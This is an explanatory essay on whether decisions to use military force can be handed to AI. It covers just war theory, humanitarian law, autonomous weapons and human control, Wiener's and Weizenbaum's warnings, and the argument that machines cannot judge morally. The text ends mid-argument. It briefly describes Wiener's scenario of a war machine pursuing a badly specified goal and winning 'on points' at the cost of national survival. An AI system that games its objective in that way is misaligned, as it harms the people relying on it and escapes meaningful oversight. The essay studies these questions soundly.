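# Whether the ethics of using military force can be delegated to AI, and why humans have kept that judgement

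## What it means to delegate a moral decision about war

Delegating military force to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine make part of a decision to fight or kill. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, and some weapons pick a target and fire with no further human action. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how much of such a decision people can and should hand over.

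The ethics of war distinguishes whether to fight at all (*jus ad bellum*) from how to fight (*jus in bello*), which includes whom to attack and how much harm to bystanders to accept. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Just War Theory* (2014) points out that a war can be just to declare but unjustly fought, or the reverse. For example, a country may have the right to resist an invasion but not to do so by shelling the invader's cities. AI could be involved in either kind of decision. A head of government might ask a model whether to respond to a border attack, and a battalion might let a drone choose which vehicle to hit.

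### The judgements that war requires

Most of the vocabulary comes from just war theory, the tradition that holds war permissible when it meets stated conditions. Its main rival is pacifism, which rejects war. Pacifist views range from refusing all killing to doubting that any actual war meets the conditions. Just war theorists take this challenge seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* grants at the outset that the justified war "might well be a chimera". Consequentialism is a general theory of ethics. In its simplest form, it holds that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative, so a consequentialist may support or oppose a war depending on what it would bring about.

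The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions for going to war. There must be a just cause, which traditional theorists limit to defending one's own state or an ally and stopping atrocities abroad. Whoever fights must have the authority to do so and must intend to secure the just cause. War must be the last resort, with no less harmful way to achieve the same end. It must have a reasonable prospect of success. It must also be proportionate, so that the good it secures outweighs the harm it does when each is given its proper moral weight.

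Part of a moral decision about war is forecasting. A handbook chapter, *Last Resort and Proportionality*, treats the prospect of success as an empirical condition, meaning that military action must in fact stand a reasonable chance of stopping the evil in question. The condition of last resort combines forecasting with moral judgement. Suppose sanctions would do far less harm than a war but are only half as likely to reverse an annexation. An analyst can estimate the harms and the odds, but the estimates don't settle the moral question of whether the government must accept the worse odds to spare lives.

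Once fighting starts, three rules of international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, govern each attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes each rule. Distinction allows forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Precautions require commanders to take all feasible steps to spare civilians: verify the target, choose the weapon and timing carefully, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

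Distinction can depend on a person's motive, even though it sounds like the simplest of these rules. The ICRC gives the case of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record much the same thing whatever his motive. If he means to sell the weapons for his own profit, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is a lawful target while he does it.

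Governments and commanders both judge proportionality, but they compare different things. A government compares fighting a war with not fighting it, while a commander compares making an attack with not making it, in a war that continues either way.

### One strike, and four things to hand over

Delegating a question means giving another agent or a system the power to settle it. Someone who only takes advice still makes the decision. "Delegating a strike" could mean handing over a task, a factual finding, a moral judgement, or the responsibility for that judgement. An invented case helps to separate them.

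A captain commands a drone unit near an enemy-held town. At nine one evening, her drone films something long under a tarpaulin in the yard of a repair shop. It may be a rocket launcher, and rockets have hit her brigade's camp twice that week. A family of four lives above the shop. She can bomb the yard now, or wait until morning, when the family usually goes out.

Keeping the drone on its circuit and calculating where a bomb would land are technical tasks. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out such work, though it is strict about most of what follows.

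Whether the object is a launcher, whether the family is at home and what the blast would do to the flat are all questions of fact. Suppose the captain's software estimates a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher, a 60 per cent chance that the family of four is at home, and a 50 per cent chance that the blast would kill any one person in the flat. Expected civilian deaths from a strike are then 0.6 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.2. If the captain waits, the software estimates a 30 per cent chance that rockets will leave the yard before morning, allowing for doubt about what the object is. A salvo would kill about five soldiers, so expected deaths from waiting are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A machine may well make all these estimates better than a tired intelligence officer.

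The captain now expects 1.2 civilian deaths if she bombs at once and 1.5 deaths among her own soldiers if she waits, so a bare sum favours bombing. Few people reason that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Most would first weight the harms by whether the captain causes them herself and whether she intends them or merely foresees them. Many also think she may give some priority to her own side. If she counts a civilian's death twice as heavily as a soldier's, the comparison becomes 2.4 against 1.5 and she should wait. If she favours her comrades, she bombs. Choosing the weight is the moral judgement, and the drone's camera can't supply it. The law doesn't set it either, because it requires her to compare civilian harm with military advantage without specifying how much harm is "excessive" for a given advantage.

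The line between factual findings and judgement is not always clear, though. Camera footage alone may not settle whether the repair shop is a military objective. In law, the shop qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC regards such classifications as partly a matter of values, which no formula fully captures.

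The 90 per cent figure doesn't settle how sure she must be before she drops a bomb beside a family's home, which is a moral question. An army can delegate that judgement without anyone noticing. If the software draws a red box around anything it scores above 80 per cent, somebody chose that threshold, perhaps an engineer two years earlier who had never heard of this town.

If she bombs at once and the family dies, someone also has to explain the decision and take the blame if it was wrong. Even a right decision leaves a moral burden. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) takes up the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders who use violence to prevent a greater evil still bear a "moral remainder", and insists that this burden stay with the humans who decide on force. The ICRC told the United Nations that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who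 use a system, never on the system.

A commander who delegates a judgement can still be responsible for having delegated it. If a colonel leaves a decision to a captain, he answers for trusting her, and she answers for what she decides. If he leaves it to software, there is no captain to answer for the decision itself. Some philosophers fear that this creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful harm.

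### "Cannot" and "should not"

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines." He meant that nobody should, since he also called for a legal ban, as Fox News reported in *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. Militaries are able to delegate such decisions in the literal sense, and have done so for decades. Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships, entered service in 1980, and *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) describes how it searches, evaluates threats and fires without operator input during the engagement.

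"Cannot" has other meanings in this debate. When the ICRC writes that humans cannot delegate the assessment of lawfulness, it means that a commander who leaves the assessment to a machine has not fulfilled her own legal duty to make it. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a machine's output is not a moral judgement at all, much as a thermometer's reading is not a feeling of cold.

None of these claims settles what people should do. Even if the philosophers are right that software only ever produces something that resembles a judgement, a commander might still let the software decide, on the ground that fewer innocent people die when she does. If they are wrong, and a machine could judge the captain's case as well as she can, there might still be reasons to keep the decision in human hands. Eggert, in *Autonomised harming*, treats the two matters separately. She first discusses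 the difficulty of fitting artificial agents, which have no rights or duties, into a morality that relies on rights and duties to determine when harming is permissible. She then examines whether the differences between such agents and human ones affect whether it is permissible to delegate life-and-death decisions.

### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not need to contain AI; the ICRC counts landmines as a crude example because the victim sets them off. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS), also includes weapons whose target parameters a human operator has set.

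A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare these systems with autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate at one stage of an operation, when force is applied. Analysts can use decision support much earlier, to draw up lists of targets, and again afterwards, to assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks him, whereas someone has to believe a mistaken recommendation and act on it before it causes harm. Because of such differences, *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) warns that a sound criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another.

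The captain had decision support. With an autonomous weapon, she might instead have released a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors match a stored target profile, to search for launchers over the whole district. She would not have known which yard it would strike, when, or who would be asleep upstairs. She would still have had to make the moral judgement, but before the facts existed and for every place where a launcher might turn up. For this reason, the ICRC argues that a user can meet the legal rules only under tight limits on the type of target, the area and the length of time.

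How much the human does also varies. In some systems a person must approve each attack, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". In others the machine attacks unless a person interrupts it, which leaves the human "on the loop". If the person does nothing, the first kind of system does not attack, but the second does. A weapon that needs nobody after activation leaves the human "out of the loop". Some equipment can work in more than one way. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the engagement to its operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

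These labels are imprecise. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, imagines a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. The commander can switch it off, so perhaps she is on the loop. But the entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages on its own, and adds that a human's ability to monitor and react to such weapons "pales in comparison to the machine". Being able to switch the gun off makes little difference if the attack is over before the commander can do so. Requiring human approval can also make little difference, because an operator under time pressure may come to accept whatever the software recommends. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision support then works as an autonomous weapon in practice. Governments have not agreed on binding rules for any of this. Draft elements from 2026 require human judgement and control, according to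 ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but in November, Anews reported, states only extended their talks for two years.

### Where the positions part

Some philosophers hold that machines can't make moral judgements, so when a commander tries to delegate one, the judgement is never made. Others would object even to a machine that judged well. They cite the responsibility gap, the respect an attacker owes the person he kills, or a soldier's ability to show mercy, which a weapon lacks.

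Defenders of delegation reply that human soldiers commit many wrongs, and that a machine which committed fewer would be the better choice. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues only against a ban, at least for now, and leaves aside whether armies should on balance use the weapons. Pacifists question whether anybody should be deciding to wage war in the first place.

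Much of the disagreement is about how well humans judge, both in cabinet rooms and at the front, how well machines judge, and whether outcomes are all that matters. If only outcomes matter, the decision should go to whichever judge does less harm, which can be settled by comparing error rates. Someone who thinks other things matter too might accept that the machine would have spared the family above the repair shop, and still want the captain to decide.

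## Why the judgement has stayed with humans

Until recently, few people had to argue that humans should make the decisions about war, because no machine could make them. The older arguments were about other questions, such as which humans may start a war and who is responsible for what an army does. They still matter because some would apply even if a machine could judge war as well as the best statesman or general, though others would then no longer hold.

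### Who may start a war

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas set three conditions for a just war, in this order: the authority of the sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. His reasons for the first, in New Advent's *Question 40. War*, concern the ruler's position more than his wisdom. A private individual with a grievance can take it to his superior's court, so he doesn't need a war, and it isn't his business to call up the people to fight one. Rulers are responsible for the whole community, so they may defend it against enemies abroad as they do against criminals at home.

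Aquinas took the rule from Augustine, who wrote nearly nine centuries earlier. In New Advent's translation, Augustine wants the supreme authority to have the power to "declare and counsel war". A more recent translation, *Part 2-2, Question 40*, has "planning" instead of "counsel". In both versions Augustine reserves more than final approval for the ruler, so a ruler who signs whatever war plan his software produces has kept less than Augustine wanted.

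Legitimate authority was never enough by itself to make a war just. Aquinas thought that cruelty or lust for power could make a war unlawful even if the right person declared it for a good cause. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, went further in *The Second Relectio*, arguing that a prince's belief in his own cause does not always make a war just, and that a subject who is convinced the war is unjust may not serve in it, even if his sovereign commands him to. This gave every soldier a share in the judgement, but a war fought largely by machines needs fewer soldiers, so fewer people are in a position to refuse.

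Later constitutions gave the power to offices. The United States Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. James Madison said in 1798 that the Constitution split the power this way because the executive is the branch most interested in war and most prone to it. Germany's Basic Law requires a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, and the consent of the upper house, to declare a state of defence. If an armed attack leaves those bodies unable to act at once, the law treats the declaration as made when the attack began. Legislatures sometimes delegate the decision. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against whoever the president determined was behind that month's attacks.

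The argument from authority doesn't weaken as machines improve. For Aquinas, a private individual may not declare war on a neighbouring country even if he is right that it deserves to be fought, and a machine that was right would have no more standing than he does. Aquinas accepted that a soldier acting on the sovereign's authority uses the sword "as commissioned by another", and a ruler might commission a weapon in much the same way. It would be a bigger step for a people to commission a machine to decide whether to fight at all, since legislators who vote for a war must face voters whose children will fight it, and a machine would not. Madison's worry that rulers go to war for glory slightly favours the machine, because software has no glory to win.

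Aquinas also barred clerics from killing in war, even those fit to fight. He let them encourage others to fight in a just war, but held that because they serve at the altar, they should be readier to shed their own blood than anyone else's. He added that fighting is not a sin. His rule is an old precedent for barring an agent from killing because of what it is, however well it might do the job. The precedent is limited because Aquinas wanted to protect the priesthood rather than the enemy.

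### Someone to answer for it

In the autumn of 1945, an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese troops in the Philippines. His troops allegedly killed, tortured and raped thousands of civilians, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, and he was charged with failing to control them. The commission heard 286 witnesses and sentenced him to hang, according to the judgment on FindLaw. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, objecting that the commission had not expressly found that Yamashita knew of the crimes. His opinion appears in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948).

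The majority let the conviction stand. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that troops whom no commander restrains will almost certainly commit atrocities, so the law relies on commanders to prevent war crimes by keeping their troops under control (ICRC, *United States, In re Yamashita*). The statute of the International Criminal Court now states this doctrine, called command responsibility, more narrowly: a commander is liable if he knew or should have known of the crimes, had effective control of the troops and failed to take reasonable measures. Navies apply a similar idea to accidents. In Filler's example, a captain loses her command after her ship collides with another through negligence, even though she was asleep in her cabin at the time.

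The doctrine of command responsibility assumes a subordinate who commits a crime and a superior who should have prevented it. Software can't commit a crime, so an autonomous weapon doesn't fit the subordinate's role well. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, considers holding the commander responsible anyway, as if the machine were one of his soldiers. He concedes that this would be unfair if the machine malfunctioned through no fault of the commander's, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only weapons they trusted.

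Software is even less suited to the superior's role. The threat of punishment is supposed to make a general supervise his troops, and it's hard to see what would make a program do the same. A reliable program might not need the threat, but Pfaff (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* that people stop following rules when nobody is held accountable for breaking them, much as office workers stop being punctual once latecomers get away with it. He expects that armies would learn to blame the machine even when a person was at fault. Philosophers dispute whether this amounts to a responsibility gap, but armies already tolerate something close to one. Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable after an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

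The law on proportionality also assumes that a person makes the judgement. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would put the same value on civilian lives and military gain. It thought that even commanders would disagree in close cases. It suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander". What that standard demands is unsettled, and is one of the two questions Henderson addresses in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*. The tribunal's judges stated the rule on proportionality for years before they first applied it to facts in 2011, in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. Military lawyers and academics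 fiercely criticised the result.

The reasonable commander standard depends on officers who have weighed civilian deaths against military gain themselves. A court could apply it to a machine's attack by asking whether a reasonable commander would have ordered that attack, and engineers might train a model to predict what experienced commanders would do. But if officers stopped making these judgements, after a generation nobody would have the experience the law relies on.

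### Bad information, and nothing better to use

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, thought that three-quarters of what a commander acts on is uncertain to some degree. Reports contradict each other, and most are wrong, so fixed rules are not enough. The commander needs what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a quick eye for the truth of a confused situation, and enough resolve to act on it while new reports keep shaking his confidence.

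That is an argument about competence, and a machine's competence can change. Fear doesn't affect software, and it can compare thousands of reports while an officer reads one. It can also make mistakes that an officer would not. Pfaff describes a system that American units in Iraq used to choose safe routes for convoys, which recommended a road where attackers then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was among the most dangerous in the area, so nobody had recorded any recent attacks there, and the software rated it safe. Anyone who had driven in that area for a few months could have explained the missing attacks. But Pfaff calls the system very rudimentary, and a better one would have counted the convoys as well as the attacks, so the episode is stronger evidence against that program than against software in general.

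Clausewitz also held that war serves a political purpose, and better information doesn't supply one. Even a general who knows exactly where the enemy is has to know what his government wants from the war before he can say whether a battle is worth the losses.

For most of history there was also no substitute for human judgement. As late as 2016, Horowitz could find no machine, even in research and development, that took over operational planning from commanders and their staffs. He could imagine one that would estimate the chance of winning, decide whether to attack, and then direct soldiers and robots, but he doubted that armed forces would trust it enough to use it. Armies now use software to draw up target lists and recommend courses of action, so the lack of a substitute becomes a weaker reason each year for leaving the judgement to humans.

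### When people gave the decision away

People sometimes handed over decisions about war long before computers existed. Croesus, king of Lydia, asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia. According to Herodotus, the oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus attacked and destroyed his own empire. He had asked the oracle to decide whether he should fight, but he had chosen the enemy himself, and he interpreted the answer in the way that suited him.

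Roman commanders left a smaller matter to the gods, which was whether the day was right for a battle they already meant to fight. Later Roman writers say that the sacred chickens refused to eat before the sea battle of Drepana in 249 BC, which was a bad omen. The consul Publius Claudius Pulcher had them thrown overboard, fought anyway and lost most of his fleet. Rome tried and fined him, so a man was held responsible even for a decision that supposedly belonged to the gods.

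In a trial by combat, two sides let a fight decide whose claim was just. Kings occasionally proposed it as a substitute for war. In 1283 Peter of Aragon and Charles of Anjou agreed to settle their quarrel over Sicily at Bordeaux, with a hundred knights each. They turned up at different hours, and each declared himself the winner. They had settled the question, the champions, the place and the stakes beforehand, and had offered to delegate only the verdict. The arrangement collapsed because neither king would be bound by it.

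A soldier who lays a landmine decides where it goes and how heavy a footstep sets it off, but no person makes the final decision about whom to attack and when. The soldier may judge correctly that only enemy troops will cross the field that month. But the mine will still be there when farmers return, and nobody will reconsider the decision before it explodes. This is a large part of why a 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines among the states that have joined it.

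Automatic ship defences such as Phalanx depend much less on judgements that can become outdated. Horowitz explains that a human operator normally identifies incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. If there are too many to handle, the operator can switch to an automatic mode that does both, and can override it to make it stop. People have already decided that anything flying at the ship like a missile is a threat worth shooting down, and at sea that assumption is usually safe. More than two dozen armed forces use such systems, and for decades almost nobody objected.

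Nuclear weapons pushed delegation much further. Filler points out that the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each left less time for decisions, so commanders had to rely on authority granted in advance. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. They would have had to judge whether the attack was real, whether they could wait and whether to fire. Eisenhower had settled who could act and in what circumstances, but he had left the decision to people, who could reassess the facts and hold back.

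The Soviet Union automated part of that chain with its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985. Outsiders know of it mainly through former officers, who say the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff went dead, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could send up rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missiles still in their silos. The machine would determine matters of fact, namely whether an attack had happened and whether the leaders were out of action. The leaders had already decided to retaliate in that event. The final step still required the officers to act, though it's unclear how free they would have felt to refuse. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, thought it made a rash launch less likely, because a leader facing a doubtful warning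 could switch Perimeter on and wait instead of firing before he was sure.

Governments delegated the decision with Phalanx and both nuclear arrangements because the person who should decide might have no time, or might be dead. They didn't claim that whoever or whatever took over would judge better.

### Progress by numbers in Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States handed part of its judgement to a set of measurements. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so commanders relied partly on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. This rewarded officers for killing and for exaggerating, and gave them little reason to ask whether a dead man had been a fighter. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed American generals who had served there. Only 2 per cent of those who replied thought the body count was a valid measure of progress.

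The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, looked more careful. Every month American advisers graded thousands of hamlets from A to E on security and development, with a separate category for those the enemy controlled, and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. At the end of 1967, about two-thirds of the population counted as relatively secure. Weeks later, the communists attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive.

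One of the conditions for fighting a war is a reasonable prospect of success. No computer decided to continue this war, but the officials who chose the indicators had partly answered whether it could succeed before any reports came in. An adviser could grade every hamlet honestly and still have nowhere on the form to record something that mattered, such as whether villagers would warn the government of an attack.

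### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described this kind of mistake before the Vietnam War made it familiar. He began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by rejecting the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. Some machines had already learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had programmed them.

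Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to control the button in a push-button war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, even national survival. Wiener compared this to old stories in which magic grants exactly what a person asks for, such as one in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

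Because machines act quickly, Wiener argued, people may not understand a machine's decision until long after it matters. Being able to stop the machine isn't enough without timely information. He compared people in that position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. People also want a machine to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders wanted of their slaves, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

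Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, but he didn't call for a ban. A cleverer machine might understand what its users meant, but that wouldn't guarantee that it pursued their purpose. It would also act faster and less predictably.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more hostile. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that Wiener's prediction had already come true, and named the target-selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Teams of programmers had built these systems over many years and then moved on. As a result, decisions followed rules that nobody knew explicitly and nobody dared change for fear of breaking the system. When Weizenbaum was a boy, his father used to end arguments by telling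 him "it is written", but he could at least read the text, imagine its human author and disagree, whereas the Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no authors. Policy makers still believed they were making the decisions, he wrote, but responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) turned this into a general limit. Its central distinction, according to a summary of the same name from the US Social Science Research Council, is that deciding is a computation someone can program, while choosing takes judgement, which includes non-mathematical things like emotion. *What computers shouldn't do*, lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists battlefield planning among the tasks he would keep from computers. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in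 some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

In the same passage, Weizenbaum also argued that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Someone who accepts only this argument should reconsider as machines improve. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that however intelligent computers become, theirs will always be "an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*). That objection would apply however much machines improve, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why being alien disqualifies a judge whose decisions are good.

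Other computer scientists disagreed. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that programs are less dangerous if they can explain their reasoning and people can override them. This answers the complaint about systems without authors fairly well, at least where there is time to read the explanation. It doesn't answer the claim that computers shouldn't do some tasks, however clearly they explain their reasoning.

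Weizenbaum also distrusted people who let technical questions replace moral ones. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed widespread use of landmines instead. In an international conference working group on computers and ethics, he gave computer scientists a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." Under that rule, anyone who thinks people ought not to wage war should also oppose using computers to wage it, however capable the computers are.

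### What a capable machine would change

Some of the reasons for leaving this judgement to humans depend on what machines couldn't do: the fog of war Clausewitz described, the lack of a substitute for human judgement, and Weizenbaum's remark that nobody could yet make computers wise. These were good reasons for a long time, and they still apply wherever software assesses a confused situation less well than an experienced officer does. As software improves, they stop applying one task at a time.

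The arguments from legitimate authority and command responsibility would hold even if machines could judge well. A brilliant machine has no more right to declare war than a brilliant private citizen, and a court can't usefully punish it. Wiener's fear that a machine will be given a badly specified purpose becomes more pressing as machines get faster and more capable. The argument from the reasonable commander standard depends partly on machines' ability, because a machine might meet the standard, but only while there are human commanders to set it.

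These surviving reasons don't require a person to choose every target. A captain who switches Phalanx on has the authority to do so, can answer for the result, and has decided in advance what it may shoot at. Delegation works when an earlier human decision covers the case that comes up, so it suits shooting down a missile over open water better than a mine triggered by a footstep in a field. The decision to go to war is harder to delegate because there is usually no earlier decision to rely on. Perimeter came closest to delegating it, but even in that case the leaders had already chosen to retaliate.

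## The case that a machine cannot make a moral judgement

Some philosophers argue that a machine cannot make a moral judgement at all, however sensible its decisions look. This objection is more basic than those from authority and command responsibility. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), is its best-known defence. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove, unlike complaints about poor target recognition. They also hoped it would not count against driverless cars, which most people welcome. They argue first that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow, and second that even a machine whose decisions were always correct would not make them for the right reasons.

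### Judgement and written rules

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a critical essay on the paper, sets out the argument about rules in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

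Purves and colleagues apply this to war by adding that those who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, a requirement they find in just war theory.

They spend little time on the first step, since computer programs consist of instructions. They rely on other moral philosophers for the second. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, a view called moral particularism. If a man is running away from a soldier, that usually counts against shooting him. It doesn't if he is running to a machine gun, but it does again if he means to disable the gun. A programmer could add each exception as somebody thought of it, but particularists expect the list never to end.

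Many philosophers who believe in principles agree that rules cannot settle every case. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought nobody could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, held that when they conflict a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which matters more. The captain facing a possible rocket launcher below a family's flat was in that position. A papal encyclical also holds that moral judgement is not calculation.

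Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). They doubt that a computer could have any of these. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions.

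A machine without judgement would be prone to moral mistakes in particular. The captain's software would make one if it had the facts and the timing right but gave the family's lives too little weight. Mistaking a drainpipe for a launcher would be an empirical mistake, and dropping the bomb an hour late, after the family had come home, would be a practical one. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do.

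### Systems that learn from examples

The argument is weakest at its first step. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, or even emulate a human brain, without anyone having to state the principles. Language models learn in roughly the first way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the examples and the preferences of the people who rate it, and nobody writes down what the model should conclude about a given moral problem.

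"Codifiable" can mean that a person could state the principles in full, which McDowell and Dancy give reasons to doubt, or only that some finite program produces the judgements. A language model is a finite program, but no line in it reads "spare the family", and its designers couldn't write out the principles behind its answers. So if codifying means stating principles, the first step of the argument is false of systems that learn. If it means having a program, the first step is true, but McDowell's and Dancy's arguments don't support the second.

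Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects most of the case against autonomous weapons but agrees that applying a moral principle always takes interpretation and can never be purely mechanical. Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, replies that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so human interpretation must be mechanical as well. This is a good reason to think a mechanism can make moral judgements, but not that anyone could write down its rules, so it supports the case for learning machines more than the case for machines that follow written rules.

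Purves and colleagues anticipated the objection that their claims might turn out false. They replied that the claims, if true, hold for all future AI and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". But the first step of their argument about rules describes one way of building a machine, and engineers have since found another. The argument therefore depends on the technology, which they had hoped to avoid. Bellaby (2021) still relied on the older picture, arguing in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that the restrictions of their coding keep autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents.

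Learning from examples doesn't by itself give a weapon moral judgement. A camera system trained on a million pictures of vehicles has learned to recognise a launcher, but not when not to attack one. Purves and colleagues had narrow systems like this in mind, which couldn't hold a conversation. Language models have been trained on court judgments, soldiers' memoirs and a good deal of moral philosophy. One of them can explain why a medic is protected, and may point out a consideration its user had missed.

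In *LAWS and the Law*, written after the release of ChatGPT, Schieman (2024) still thought that obeying the laws of war would be very hard for a machine. A computer command is completely concrete, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations, and legal rules mostly lie somewhere between. Soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what those laws required. Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, considers that understanding an achievement that machines had generally not matched. Current models can sensibly apply an abstract legal rule to a case described to them, so the gap is much smaller than it was. Applying such a rule on a battlefield is harder, because the enemy is trying to mislead observers.

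Learning also makes a weapon's principles harder to check. A lawyer can read a written rule and object to it before the weapon leaves the factory, but nobody can read a trained network's principles, so people have to infer them from tests. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, notes that autonomous systems are in any case less predictable than merely automated ones. An army might program a weapon to attack only enemy tanks and still find it hard to predict which tank it would attack, where, or when.

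### Doing the judging beforehand

Burri's own reply would work even if the argument about rules were sound. She argues that a weapon doesn't need moral judgement if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can identify "sufficient conditions for the morally permissible infliction of lethal harm". Suppose a naval commander has established that any submarine in a certain stretch of sea this week must belong to the enemy, and that sinking it would harm no one else. The weapon then only has to recognise a submarine, not plan missions or replace soldiers everywhere.

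This is a strong reply because it holds even if everything Purves and colleagues say about machines is true. But it permits much less than armies might want. The facts the commander established must still be true when the weapon fires, and before then a crew may surrender or a lifeboat may drift into the area. In a town, she could rarely be sure enough that nothing would change. Arandjelović accepts the reply but complains that it is needlessly limited.

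A weapon might also lack moral judgement yet make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Philosophical Disquisitions compares an imagined soldier, whose moral judgement is sound but who is slow and misreads the battlefield, with a machine that can't use moral reasons. The soldier picks the wrong target in 20 of every 100 attacks, and the machine in five. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to think that his use of judgement justifies 15 more wrongful attacks. Purves and colleagues concede that this objection has some force, but their main answer is that fighting justly takes more than hitting the right targets.

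### The sociopath and the racist

Suppose, then, that a machine never chose a wrong target. Purves and colleagues would still object to it, and their reasoning comes to this:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
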